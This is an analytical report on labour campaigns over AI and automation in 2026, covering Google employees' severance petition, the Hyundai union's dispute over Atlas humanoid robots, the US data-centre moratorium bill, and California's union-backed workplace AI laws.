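On 16 July 2026 more than 100 employees rallied outside Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Earlier that day about 20 of them had gone to the offices of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and two senior vice presidents, Rick Osterloh and Nick Fox. All three were out, so the workers pushed copies of the petition under their doors. At Pichai's office, a staff member promised to pass it on. Union leaders called this a productive conversation, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). The union asked for an answer within two weeks, according to KALW's *Google workers are demanding job security protections* (2026). Google did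 not comment to Quartz or KQED.

### Whether the campaign won the buyouts

The union claims one success, Google's voluntary exit packages. Google offered them to its Platforms and Devices division on 30 January 2025, 23 days after the petition appeared. Further rounds followed in human resources, legal affairs, YouTube and other divisions, then in Britain. By the union's count, Google had offered packages to more than 70,000 people by April 2026. The union quotes Pichai as saying that the company introduced the packages after listening to employees, because "It gives people agency".

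Pichai's remark is good evidence that staff opinion played some part, but Google also had its own reasons to offer buyouts. In October 2024 its new chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that cutting costs would be a priority as the company spent more on AI infrastructure, according to Newsio (2025). Buyouts can appeal to a firm that wants a smaller payroll because they cause less anger than layoffs. Staff had asked for voluntary redundancies as early as March 2023, but the first major round on the union's timeline came almost two years later, when Google was looking for savings.

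Microsoft's buyouts and job cuts support the financial explanation. In April 2026 the company announced what it called its first large-scale voluntary buyout in 51 years. According to News Anyway's *Big Tech Voluntary Buyouts Reshape How Silicon Valley Cuts Jobs* (2026), Microsoft offered 8 to 39 weeks' pay to US employees whose age and years of service totalled at least 70. About 8,750 people qualified and more than 30% accepted. Laszlo Bock, a former head of human resources at Google, told the outlet that such schemes become more appealing as technology companies' workforces age. Microsoft still cut about 4,800 more jobs that summer, and in October it offered buyouts to about 60,000 people.

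The figure of 70,000 for Google's buyout scheme counts people who could apply, and neither the union nor Google has said how many left. *Google extends voluntary buyout offers to employees in several countries* (Kaesebier, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company extended the offers to some staff in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. In Switzerland, those who accepted received a month's salary for each year of service, up to a year's pay. One person there said that at least four members of a team of about 50 had accepted.

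At least once, Google offered buyouts in a division and later laid off people there. The union had asked for buyouts before layoffs, so this didn't breach its demand, but it shows that the demand offers less job security than the campaign's name suggests. A volunteer who leaves may save a colleague's job, or may only reduce the number of people Google has to dismiss.

Executives have presented the buyout packages as a way out for staff who no longer feel aligned with the company's pace or direction. Past offers excluded Google Cloud and DeepMind, the parts of the company that matter most to its AI plans, so an engineer there who thought Google was moving too fast could resign but would not receive the payment. Google has met only one of the union's four demands, the one on buyouts, and only in some divisions. It has announced no policy on the other three.

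### Layoffs and AI at the four companies

It is often unclear whether AI caused a particular layoff, partly because it can do so in two ways. Software may take over someone's tasks, as Jassy predicted at Amazon. Or a company may cut its payroll to help pay for data centres, so people can lose jobs that AI cannot do. KQED noted that Oracle, Meta, LinkedIn and Amazon had all laid off thousands of people since 2022 while citing the need to move money towards AI.

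Google has not confirmed that AI caused its job cuts, TechSpot noted. TechCrunch's reporting, cited by KQED, suggests that Google dismissed between 1,500 and 3,000 engineers in roughly the first half of 2026. But Alphabet's workforce grew from 194,668 at the end of March to 204,757 at the end of September, according to *Google Confirms Wider Employee Buyouts Amid Heavy AI Spending* (Abdullahi, 2026). Alphabet's capital spending in the first nine months of the year was about $132 billion, up from $63.6 billion a year earlier. These figures fit a company that is moving money and jobs towards AI better than one that is replacing its staff with AI. They can't rule out replacement in particular teams, since a company may cut programmers in one division while hiring salespeople in another.

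This uncertainty would affect the two campaigns differently. Amazon's working groups would have had influence over "AI-related" layoffs, so the company could have avoided involving them by blaming a reorganisation. Galetti's January email mentioned a review of "our organization, our priorities", which would fit that explanation well. Google's union wants the same severance for everyone the company lays off, so a dismissed worker would not have to prove that AI was responsible. That makes the union's demand easier to enforce, though it leaves the decision to cut jobs entirely with management.

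Chinese courts recently ruled that replacing someone with AI is not a lawful ground for dismissal, according to The Next Web. In May 2026 Governor Newsom signed an executive order on preparing California for job losses from AI, and the options it raised included severance standards.

Staff at Microsoft and Meta have also protested, though on narrower subjects. Microsoft staff campaigned over Israel. Shortly before Meta's latest round of cuts, its employees protested about software that tracked their mouse movements. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) linked to its report that Meta was laying off 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, amid AI changes. Those layoffs helped spur the Google campaign, according to The Next Web. Apart from the Amazon group, Rosner-Uddin found few signs of organised resistance among staff of the large cloud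 companies to the rapid building of data centres.

### How much of each workforce signed

The Google petition's 4,500 signatures equal about 2.3% of Alphabet's workforce, which was 198,933 on 30 June 2026. The Amazon letter's 1,235 signatures equal about 0.08% of the roughly 1.53 million people Amazon employed when the letter came out, though many of them work in warehouses and may never have seen it. If all the signatories worked in offices, they would make up 0.35% of Amazon's 350,000 corporate staff, but the true share is lower because the list includes pickers, packers and drivers.

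The Google percentage probably understates support among the people the union was trying to reach, because its campaign covered two countries while the workforce figure is worldwide. But the union had collected signatures for 18 months, and some signers must have left or lost their jobs in that time. Amazon's organisers published their letter with about 1,000 signatures and added roughly 200 more. The two campaigns also asked for different things. An employee who wants better severance can sign the Google petition without having an opinion on Gaza, renewable energy or the speed of AI, whereas the Amazon letter combined all of these.

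Neither percentage measures the views of employees who did not sign. Some will have disagreed with the demands, some will not have heard of them, and some will have feared for their jobs. Amazon's signatories were promised anonymity, but they still had to trust a campaign group with their details while the company was cutting thousands of jobs.

A signature also doesn't show how much more someone would do in support. Only about one in 45 of the Google petition's signatories came to the rally, although many worked too far away to attend. Still, even if every member of the Alphabet Workers Union had signed, at least 3,000 signatories would have come from outside it. The petition also drew over four times as many names as the letter against Google's classified Pentagon contract had by early May, although that letter had been collecting signatures for only a few weeks.

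## The Hyundai union's demand for a say over humanoid robots

On 22 January 2026 the union representing Hyundai Motor's production workers in South Korea warned the carmaker that no robot would enter its plants without an agreement between labour and management. Google's petitioners had asked for better terms for people who lose their jobs and left decisions about technology to management. The Hyundai workers were in a stronger position, with a recognised union of about 39,600 members and a contract that gives it a part in decisions affecting employment. The warning applied only to Hyundai's use of robots, and the union did not ask anyone to stop developing them.

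### What Hyundai had announced

On 5 January, at the CES technology fair in Las Vegas, Hyundai Motor Group presented the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot developed by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Boston Dynamics (2026) said that Atlas would be working in the Metaplant, the group's new car factory in Georgia, by 2028, and that the group aimed to expand its use worldwide by 2030. The robots would start with logistics and move on to more complex assembly in 2030.

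According to Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*, the group also plans to be able to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, and to put more than 25,000 robots, including Atlas, into the plants of Hyundai and its sister company Kia. Georgia was the first site, and the group gave no separate date for its plants in Korea.

### What the union said

The union, a branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, said in a newsletter that "not a single robot using new technology will be allowed to enter the workplace" without a labour-management agreement. The translation is from Yang and Jin's report for Reuters. The union predicted "employment shocks" and said that workers could not welcome the robots under any circumstances.

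Much of the coverage left out the condition about an agreement, which made the demand sound like a ban. Park, the head of the metal workers' union and a former Hyundai assembly worker, explained the difference in an April interview with The Korea Times (2026). Park opposed management pushing robots through "unilaterally", without serious negotiation, and added that if companies insisted on doing so, a Luddite-style movement might be exactly what workers needed.

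The newsletter also covered Hyundai's transfer of production overseas. *현대차 노조 “노사합의 없이 아틀라스 1대도 도입 못해”* (Kim, 2026) reports that the union described both this and the robots as unilateral decisions made without its agreement.

The union said a Hyundai worker earns about 100 million won ($68,000) a year on average, so staffing one position around the clock takes three workers and 300 million won a year. It argued that a robot costs only its upkeep once the company has bought it. The union called this difference a convenient justification for owners who want to maximise long-term profit.

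The union left out the price of the robot, but industry estimates put it at roughly 200 million won, with upkeep of 14 million won a year. On those figures, a robot that replaced all three workers would pay for itself in a little over eight months, and one that replaced a single worker would do so in about two years and four months. Both calculations assume that the robot works as well as a person and leave out the cost of installing it, training it and stopping the line when it fails.

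In The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor's humanoid push meets labor wall*, a robotics researcher at a state-run institute said Atlas would need at least four to five years to become meaningfully useful in factories, and far longer to repay the investment. Chang Tai-woo, an industrial engineer at Kyonggi University, thought that replacing skilled workers on a large scale would require something close to artificial general intelligence and was decades away, a forecast that depends on how fast AI improves. Even if these forecasts are right, the union had reason to act early, because unions have more influence before a company buys the machines and redesigns its lines around them.

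### Consent clauses in Korean contracts

Hyundai's collective agreement requires labour and management to deliberate and decide together on matters that affect employment, according to the Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026), a Korean daily. On its face, this goes further than the American duty to bargain, because a company that must decide together with its union cannot go ahead alone when talks fail.

But the provision applies only if a robot affects employment, and the two sides can disagree about whether it does. A company could call the first few machines a trial, or say that they only lift heavy parts. The union's January demand avoided this problem by requiring agreement for every robot, whatever its effect on jobs.

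Joint decisions have tended to settle the terms of a change and have seldom prevented it. Woo and Kim reported in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'* that the union agreed in 2020 to a simplified production method called One-Kit, even though it implied fewer jobs. A special agreement in 2023 set out how the company would pursue new businesses, partly to calm fears about jobs making engines and transmissions, which electric cars don't need. Chang recalled that the union had also fiercely opposed "smart factory" technology when a government programme introduced it in 2014. Hyundai now uses it throughout its operations, including at Ulsan, its largest plant.

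In June 2026, the union agreed that Hyundai could demolish and rebuild Plant 1 at Ulsan. Herald Business reported that the displaced workers won priority for places at the new electric-vehicle factory and a right to return after the rebuilding. The two sides left compensation for the 40-month shutdown to later talks, and some union members complained that Kia's workers had done better.

Kia's union asked in 2025 for a committee devoted to AI. The objection was that AI affected employment and so belonged in Kia's existing Employment Stability Committee, where the union and management discuss matters such as how many cars each line makes (Asia Economy, *Union Calls for "AI Committee"*).

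### How the company, investors, the press and the president reacted

Investors had welcomed the robots. Hyundai's shares rose about 65%, from 308,500 won on 6 January to 510,000 won on 23 January, the day after the union's warning. The union said it did not know whether to laugh or cry, because the market now valued its employer as a robot company.

The company's president, José Muñoz, told a conference that nobody should see robots merely as a way to reduce the workforce. In May the group raised the post of labour-relations chief to president level and gave it to Kia's president, Choi Jun-young. Asia Today (2026), a Korean newspaper, linked the change to disputes over AI and over bargaining with subcontractors' staff. Hyundai said it wanted consistent guidelines across the group.

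Much of the Korean press treated the union as an obstacle. *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant* (Chea, 2026) called it "hard-line" and first quoted the ban on robots without its condition, which appeared only later in the article. The headline of Segye Ilbo's *'킹산직' 현대차 노조 '연봉 1400만원'짜리 로봇에 반기* used a slang term for enviably well-paid factory workers and contrasted them with a robot whose "salary" of 14 million won was its estimated upkeep. But the same article quoted Lee Ho-geun, a professor of automotive engineering, suggesting that the union accept robots in return for retraining and some guarantee of work until retirement.

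At a meeting with senior aides on 29 January, President Lee Jae-myung referred to a union that had apparently declared it would keep robots out of the workplace, though he did not name Hyundai. Lee thought the declaration was probably a bargaining tactic. He compared robots to steam engines, which workers had once tried to smash, and said that nobody could avoid "a massive cart" that was already rolling and that society had to adapt quickly.

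President Lee, too, left out the union's condition, but he took the danger to jobs seriously. In Asia Economy's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots*, Lee predicts that the owners of the means of production will grow enormously rich while most people struggle to find work, and calls for a serious discussion of a "basic society" to deal with this. Lee and the union agreed on much of the problem, but the union wanted to negotiate before the robots came, while Lee wanted the state to prepare people for their arrival.

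Earlier the same day, the union had issued a separate statement about DF247, a plan for a factory staffed only by robots and running day and night. It said group executives had made the plan a priority at a forum that month. "There is no place for humans anywhere in the plan," the union said, as The Korea Times' *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era* (2026) reported.

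### Robots in the 2026 wage talks

The union set its demands for the annual talks in April. For the first time, they included job guarantees and protection of working conditions when the company introduced AI, according to Asia Today. The union also wanted a rise of 149,600 won in monthly base pay, 30% of the previous year's net profit as bonuses, and a later retirement age. It asked Hyundai to replace hourly pay with a full monthly salary, because workers who kept their jobs but lost hours to robots would otherwise earn less.

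The union and Hyundai formally discussed AI at the eighth round of talks, on 4 June. The union wanted joint discussions on job insecurity and a commitment that AI would not be used to replace workers. Hyundai refused, saying that existing laws, including Korea's AI Basic Act, already gave enough protection and that it was too early to predict the effect on employment. The second argument was odd because Hyundai had already announced how many robots it wanted, though nobody yet knew how many jobs they would replace.

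The union broke off the talks on 12 June, and on 24 June 86.65% of all its members voted to allow a strike. When talks resumed on 2 July, the two sides remained far apart on pay but provisionally agreed that Hyundai would consult the union on new businesses that affected employment. Lee Chan-woo, in *'기본급 7만9000원' 거부한 현대차 노조…미래사업 협의체는 합의*, expected this to extend consultation from cars to AI, robots and hydrogen. In January the union had demanded that its agreement be required, which is stronger than consultation because a company can consult a union and then overrule it.

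The first strike began on 13 July. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) overstates the part robots played by presenting the stoppages as a fight over Atlas. Money Today's *Performance bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won* (2026) names a larger bonus, the reinstatement of dismissed workers and the retirement age as the main disputes. The provisional deal on new businesses also came 11 days before the strike, when pay was still deadlocked. The metal workers' union had already called a general strike for 15 July, the date Yoo gives for the walkout, amid a dispute over whether Hyundai must bargain with its subcontractors' workers. Robots did matter to the wider dispute, and The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) lists new technology among the key issues that delayed a settlement.

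The stoppages totalled 60 hours and included the union's first full-day strike in ten years, on 21 August. Industry sources estimated the loss at around 55,000 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales.

The two sides reached a deal on 25 August. Workers got 100,000 won more a month in base pay, a bonus of 400% of base pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 shares each. The union accepted that the company could not survive without robots and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines). In return, Hyundai promised to share its progress on new technology openly and respond to industry changes jointly with the union, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026). Hyundai will also hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. On 31 August, 61.55% of those voting approved the deal.

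The published terms of the deal include no timetable for robots, no limit on their number and no guarantee of existing jobs. The view reported in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (Kwon and Hwang, 2026), that the two sides had traded the speed of the factory's transformation against job security, therefore seems too generous to both. The 500 new posts equal about 1.3% of the union's membership, and Hyundai could fill them and still employ fewer people by 2030 if more workers retire than it replaces. Press accounts mention no change to the older clause on matters affecting employment, so the union can presumably still invoke it when the first Atlas is due in Ulsan.

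The strike also did less to win the technology clause than its cost suggests. Kia's union reached its own deal the same day without striking, and iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site, reports that in a separate accord the company and union promised to respond together to industrial change and work towards stable employment. Hyundai's workers won more money, but the promise they got about robots was softer than the binding rules on AI that Hollywood's writers had won after striking.

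### A veto in one company, and robots in plants abroad

Even a firm veto for Hyundai's union would not have applied to the rest of the industry, and the American dockers' ban on automated equipment has the same limit. Tesla, which has no company-wide union, was already testing its own humanoid, Optimus, in its Texas factory. If the robots proved cheaper than people, a veto would have left Hyundai with higher labour costs than its rivals, which gives any single employer a strong reason to refuse a veto or find a way around it.

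If the government slowed the use of humanoids across the industry, it would remove that disadvantage among companies producing in Korea, though not against factories elsewhere. Hyundai has no power to grant the union such a rule, and President Lee had made plain that he would not try to stop the adoption of robots. A law would also cover workers the union does not bargain for, such as those at Hyundai's subcontractors. Hyundai refused to discuss these workers during the talks, saying they were not a party to them, and a contractual veto would protect them only if the union chose to use it that way.

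A union can also trade away a veto, as Hyundai's did when it accepted robots in principle as part of a deal that included pay and new posts. This is useful to members, who may prefer a bonus now to a production line without robots in 2030. But it does little to address the union's wider worry that robots across Korean industry would leave too few people with wages to buy what the factories make.

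The union's influence is also limited because Hyundai plans to introduce the robots first in Georgia. The Korean contract cannot give the union a say over the tools in an American factory, where, according to The Korea Herald, there is no union resistance. Hyundai intends to raise the Georgia Metaplant's capacity from 300,000 to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028. If robots make cars cheaper to build there, the company has a reason to send it work that Ulsan would have done, and Korean jobs could disappear even if no robots entered Korean plants. The union's complaint about production moving abroad was therefore part of its argument about robots. American tariffs on imported cars also already give Hyundai a reason to build in the United States.

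Chang expects companies to test and prove new technology in foreign plants before bringing it to Korea. Hyundai would then have working robots and cost figures from Georgia, and the union could no longer argue that the machines were untested. Chang also warned that resistance may protect jobs in the short term but weaken Korean manufacturing if others develop the core technology elsewhere.

Chea wrote in the Korean press that even carmakers with strong unions had met no serious resistance to humanoids, and cited BMW and Mercedes-Benz. But BMW ran its robot in South Carolina and Mercedes tested its own in Hungary, so neither case shows what German workers would accept in their own plants.

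The union has leverage as long as Hyundai depends on Ulsan, which builds about 6,000 cars a day. A strike there would stop far more production than Georgia could replace, even at its planned capacity. The two sides have postponed their dispute over a larger bonus until the 2027 talks. Those talks also give the union a chance to negotiate a firmer right than "joint response" before Atlas is due to start work in Georgia.

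## US unions, the data-centre moratorium and California's workplace AI bills

American unions took their demands about AI to Congress and California's legislature in 2026, but they disagreed openly about how much to ask for. Unions of nurses, university teachers and flight attendants backed a bill to halt the building of AI data centres, the large computer sites where companies train and run their models. Unions of electricians and builders opposed it. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, did not support a moratorium and campaigned for rules on how employers use AI. Its biggest success was in California, where Governor Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had prioritised.

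### What the moratorium bill would halt

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he had drawn up with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law, and builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. Data centres already in operation could keep running. The ban would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover sites of more than 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very high power per rack of computers, whatever their use.

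Under the bill, the halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, include policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and make AI companies share their wealth with the public. Local communities could reject new data centres, which would have to create union jobs at prevailing wages and could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or take government subsidies.

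A law on product safety alone would therefore leave the halt in place. The condition on jobs may be the hardest to meet, because Congress would first have to agree on how to prevent displacement, and the bill suggests no method.

Sanders described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). This overstates the bill's effect, because companies could still train new models on their existing computers and employers could still buy AI tools. But the ban on upgrades would roughly freeze computing capacity in the United States, and developers have relied on ever more of it. Development would therefore probably slow, though nobody can predict by how much.

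The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. The sponsors wanted to stop a global race to eliminate jobs, and without this clause companies could ship their chips abroad and build there. At first the ban would cover nearly every country, since few if any have laws that would qualify. It could do little about Chinese data centres that use Chinese chips.

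The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by WRTV, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. The March announcement referred to protecting "the future of humanity", but the summary in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) refers to "long-term economic and social stability" instead. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

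According to Sanders's office, by March more than 100 communities had adopted local moratoriums on data centres, and 12 states were considering statewide ones.

### Construction jobs against fears of displacement

Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* lists National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants among the bill's supporters. Jamie Brown, a co-president of the nurses' union, called the growth of data centres "a public health crisis, an environmental crisis, and a workers' rights crisis". People in these professions don't build data centres, so a halt would do them little harm at work. But they are affected by AI tools that their employers choose, and nurses may also treat patients who live near polluting sites.

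The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) campaigns against any ban. It asks members to write to Congress and gives them a ready-made social media post, in which it argues that bans would "eliminate good-paying union jobs". North America's Building Trades Unions, which represents construction unions, also supports building data centres. In June its president, Sean McGarvey, attended the groundbreaking for a 1.4-gigawatt site that Oracle and OpenAI plan in Saline Township, Michigan, and said members were proud to help build it. Many residents had opposed the project, and Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, a cosponsor of the House bill, called it "disgusting".

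Electricians on a site like Saline would lose their work as soon as the bill took effect. Nurses and lecturers would gain protection against displacement only if Congress then passed the other laws, which might take years. The two groups could therefore disagree about the bill even if they held the same view of AI's dangers.

In June, Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, answered the construction unions by saying that good union jobs now were fine, but that a short burst of them would not help workers if it came "at the cost of the decimation of many, many long-term jobs". This is a strong argument if data centres destroy more jobs than they create. But halting construction would not by itself save those long-term jobs, because employers could keep automating with the computing power already available. The bill's protection for those jobs depends on the conditions for lifting the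 halt.

The sponsors tried to accommodate the construction unions. Data centres built after the moratorium would need registered apprenticeships and project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions for everyone on a building site. But the building trades already have work on sites such as Saline, and the bill would take those jobs away in return for a promise of later ones.

Unions on both sides of the dispute belong to the AFL-CIO. In June its president, Liz Shuler, told Punchbowl News that AI needed guardrails, but "we just don't think that a moratorium is the way to get there". Workplace guardrails do electricians no harm and give nurses part of what they want, so the federation can call for them without taking sides between its members.

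Some coverage blurred this position. Futurism reported on a joint press conference that spring at which Shuler, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) appeared with Sanders. It said the leaders renewed Sanders's call for a pause on AI development until there were safety nets for displaced workers, but none of the three union leaders asks for a pause in the remarks it quotes. Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous", Fain demanded a fair share of the profits for the working class, and Weingarten wanted Congress to make sure that people, not chatbots, were in charge.

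In 2025 Weingarten's own union, the AFT, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, an AI training centre for teachers in New York, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Weingarten argued that teachers should be "in the driver's seat" when AI enters classrooms. The idea for the academy grew out of a partnership that Microsoft and the AFL-CIO began in 2023.

Lois Weiner, an author and teacher union activist, told Truthout that leaders had made these decisions without an informed debate among members. Trevor Griffey, a labour historian and officer of an AFT local in California, objected that the national union now spent too much effort helping teachers adapt to AI and too little building their power in school districts. Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist who first proposed the centre, gave critics more to object to by suggesting that lessons from training teachers might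 apply to other occupations.

A union can train its members to use a technology and still want laws to control it, so taking the money does not make Weingarten's criticism insincere. But the union would find it harder to back a moratorium that would stop its funders from building data centres.

### The AFL-CIO's agenda and its survey

The AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI on 15 October 2025. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive agenda for "worker-centered" AI from the federation, which represents nearly 15 million people. According to a summary by the AFL-CIO's Union Label and Service Trades Department, the initiative calls for a right for workers to know when AI influences decisions about their employment, a ban on discrimination, access to training, and a role for workers and their unions in decisions about how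 AI is "designed, deployed, and managed".

The agenda's principles come closest to addressing the development of AI with the word "designed", and there the federation asks for a voice in the work, not for it to slow down. The other principles concern deployment. The initiative also aims to prevent unjust layoffs and AI-powered surveillance, according to *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI* by SHRM, an association of human resources managers.

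Shuler used stronger language in April 2026 at the National Press Club in Washington, calling AI the biggest threat to working people of our lifetime. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports Shuler's account of a worker who felt ill and died after an AI system told them to keep working or risk dismissal. Shuler said the federation was "not anti-technology" but "anti-greed".

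Shuler also presented a survey of more than 1,200 workers. About half said their employers already used AI. Ninety-five per cent wanted a human to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay, 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, and 92% wanted transparency. Only 7% said their employer had told them about such monitoring. That last figure is hard to interpret, because some of the other 93% probably work for employers who do not monitor them with AI.

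The AFL-CIO published its polling in May. It worked with the polling firm David Binder Research and also drew on surveys by Data for Progress, according to *New Polling Shows 'More Than 9 In 10 Favor Pro-Worker' AI Agenda* (2026). Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* reported that the published poll had 1,588 respondents. That is more than Shuler had cited, possibly because some respondents were voters without jobs.

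The Union Advocate's *Poll shows workers trust unions to deliver AI guardrails* (2026) reported that 38% of respondents trusted unions to protect workers from AI and 12% did not, a net score of +26. No other institution had a positive net score. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reported that 17% had a positive view of the Democratic Party, 10% of the Republicans and 6% of employers. It added that every protection the pollsters tested won at least 75% support. Stronger union contracts, the usual means by which unions win the rules they propose, had the least support, at 75%.

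The federation paid for a poll about its own proposals, and people readily approve of protections when no trade-off is mentioned. Union leaders often cite a Gallup poll, released in September 2025, that did mention one. It found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules to protect them from AI even if those rules slowed innovation, according to the Mountain View Voice. This is better evidence that the public would accept some slowing of AI, though it doesn't show how much, or whether people would support a halt to construction.

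Because Congress has not acted, the AFL-CIO has pursued its agenda mainly through bargaining and state legislatures.

### The "No Robo Bosses" veto

On 13 October 2025, two days before the AFL-CIO launched its agenda, Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", a defeat for California's unions. The bill, written by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. It would also have barred them from using such systems to punish staff for unionising or to infer their religion and other protected characteristics (Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025)).

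SB 7 went well beyond dismissals. It would have required employers to give staff and job applicants written notice before using an automated system in any employment decision, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Newsom said he shared McNerney's concern but complained that the bill "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also said it failed to deal directly with misuse, and he objected to "overly broad restrictions" on employers' use of the systems, HR Dive reported. His complaint about notices was reasonable, since a shop that used simple software to arrange shifts might have had to give written notice of it.

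In early February 2026 Shuler went to Sacramento with Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, and told Newsom that if he wanted to be president of the United States he had to address AI's effect on workers (*Union leaders have a message for Newsom*, Mendocino Voice, 2026). Presidential ambition could also have pushed Newsom the other way. The Mountain View Voice reported that Julie Salley, a consultant to a state assembly committee, told students that week that a governor who might run for federal office would not want to cause a recession by hurting companies' profits.

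### The nine bills of September 2026

By September, nine union-sponsored AI bills were on Newsom's desk. The sponsors were the state labour federation, the Teamsters, the California Nurses Association, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and SAG-AFTRA, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Shuler wrote to Newsom that the bills were "a floor to protect workers from the worst abuse of AI".

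Seven of the nine can be identified from press reports and the sponsors' announcements. The eighth was almost certainly AB 1609, which the CWA sponsored. The ninth probably came from SAG-AFTRA and may have been a measure against deepfakes of people's faces and voices, which were among the subjects of the laws Newsom signed on 30 September.

| Bill | Main rule | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act") | A person must confirm a dismissal or disciplinary decision based mainly on software | Signed; starts July 2027 |
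| SB 951 | Notices of mass layoffs must say when automation is the cause and which jobs it replaces | Signed; starts January 2027 |
| AB 1883 | Employers may not use AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems | Signed; starts January 2027 |
| AB 1331 | Employers may not use surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms | Signed |
| AB 1979 | Licensed professionals must use their own judgement when AI informs patient care | Signed; starts January 2027 |
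| AB 1609 | Large businesses must identify chatbots and try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request | Signed; starts January 2027 |
| AB 2575 | Employers may not punish health workers for following or overriding AI recommendations | Vetoed |
| SB 903 | Therapists may use AI only for support tasks, and chatbots may not deliver therapy without federal clearance | Vetoed |

McNerney had rewritten the robo-boss bill, as SB 947, to meet Newsom's objections. The new bill would still forbid employers to use software to infer protected characteristics or to punish workers for exercising their legal rights. But it would require human review and notice only for discipline and dismissal, and employers would have to notify staff only after using the software, whereas SB 7 would have required notice beforehand. The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 votes to 14, according to California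 Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains how the law will work. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for low productivity. A person must check the recommendation against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. The employer cannot use the recommendation if the evidence doesn't support it. If the employer does dismiss the worker, it must tell them in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human confirmed the result. The worker can ask for a description of the data about them.

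These duties apply only when an employer relies "primarily" on the software. An employer that calls it one factor among several can avoid the notice, and a dismissed worker would struggle to prove otherwise. The bill also lost an appeals process for workers, its coverage of contractors and the right to sue to make an employer comply, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), a reprint of an earlier version of Johnson's article. Gonzalez agreed that the bill should have been stronger but said nobody should suffer the indignity of dismissal by an algorithm.

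The ban on inferring emotions addresses a complaint from Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the hospital group Kaiser Permanente. Kaiser uses software that scores her empathy, and she says she struggles with it because her voice is hoarse. She told CBS News (*California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*) that pop-up messages tell her to change how she sounds, even while she is listening for symptoms of an emergency. AB 1883 seems to cover such software, although an employer might argue that it assesses the quality of service rather than infers emotions. The law also exempts tools that ensure safety, and lawyers are unsure how far the exemption extends.

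The chatbot rule was the CWA's bill, and many of the union's members work in call centres. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which will need enough human agents to answer requests, so it protects some jobs indirectly. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the rule exempts hospitals' communications about care. It may therefore do little for someone in Pillion's job.

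Newsom approved AB 1979, which requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff exercise independent judgement, and medical boards can discipline violations. But he vetoed AB 2575, which would have let nurses complain to the state labour commissioner if their employer punished them for overriding a program's recommendation.

Newsom objected that the commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. That would matter if a case depended on whether the nurse had been right about the patient, but in many cases the question would be why the employer had punished her, and labour agencies routinely decide such questions. He also called it impractical to test for retaliation, as the bill did, by whether the employer had acted "solely based on" the override.

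He vetoed the psychotherapy bill because he thought its broad definitions would harm legitimate clinical tools. In both veto messages he praised the aims and asked legislators to try again.

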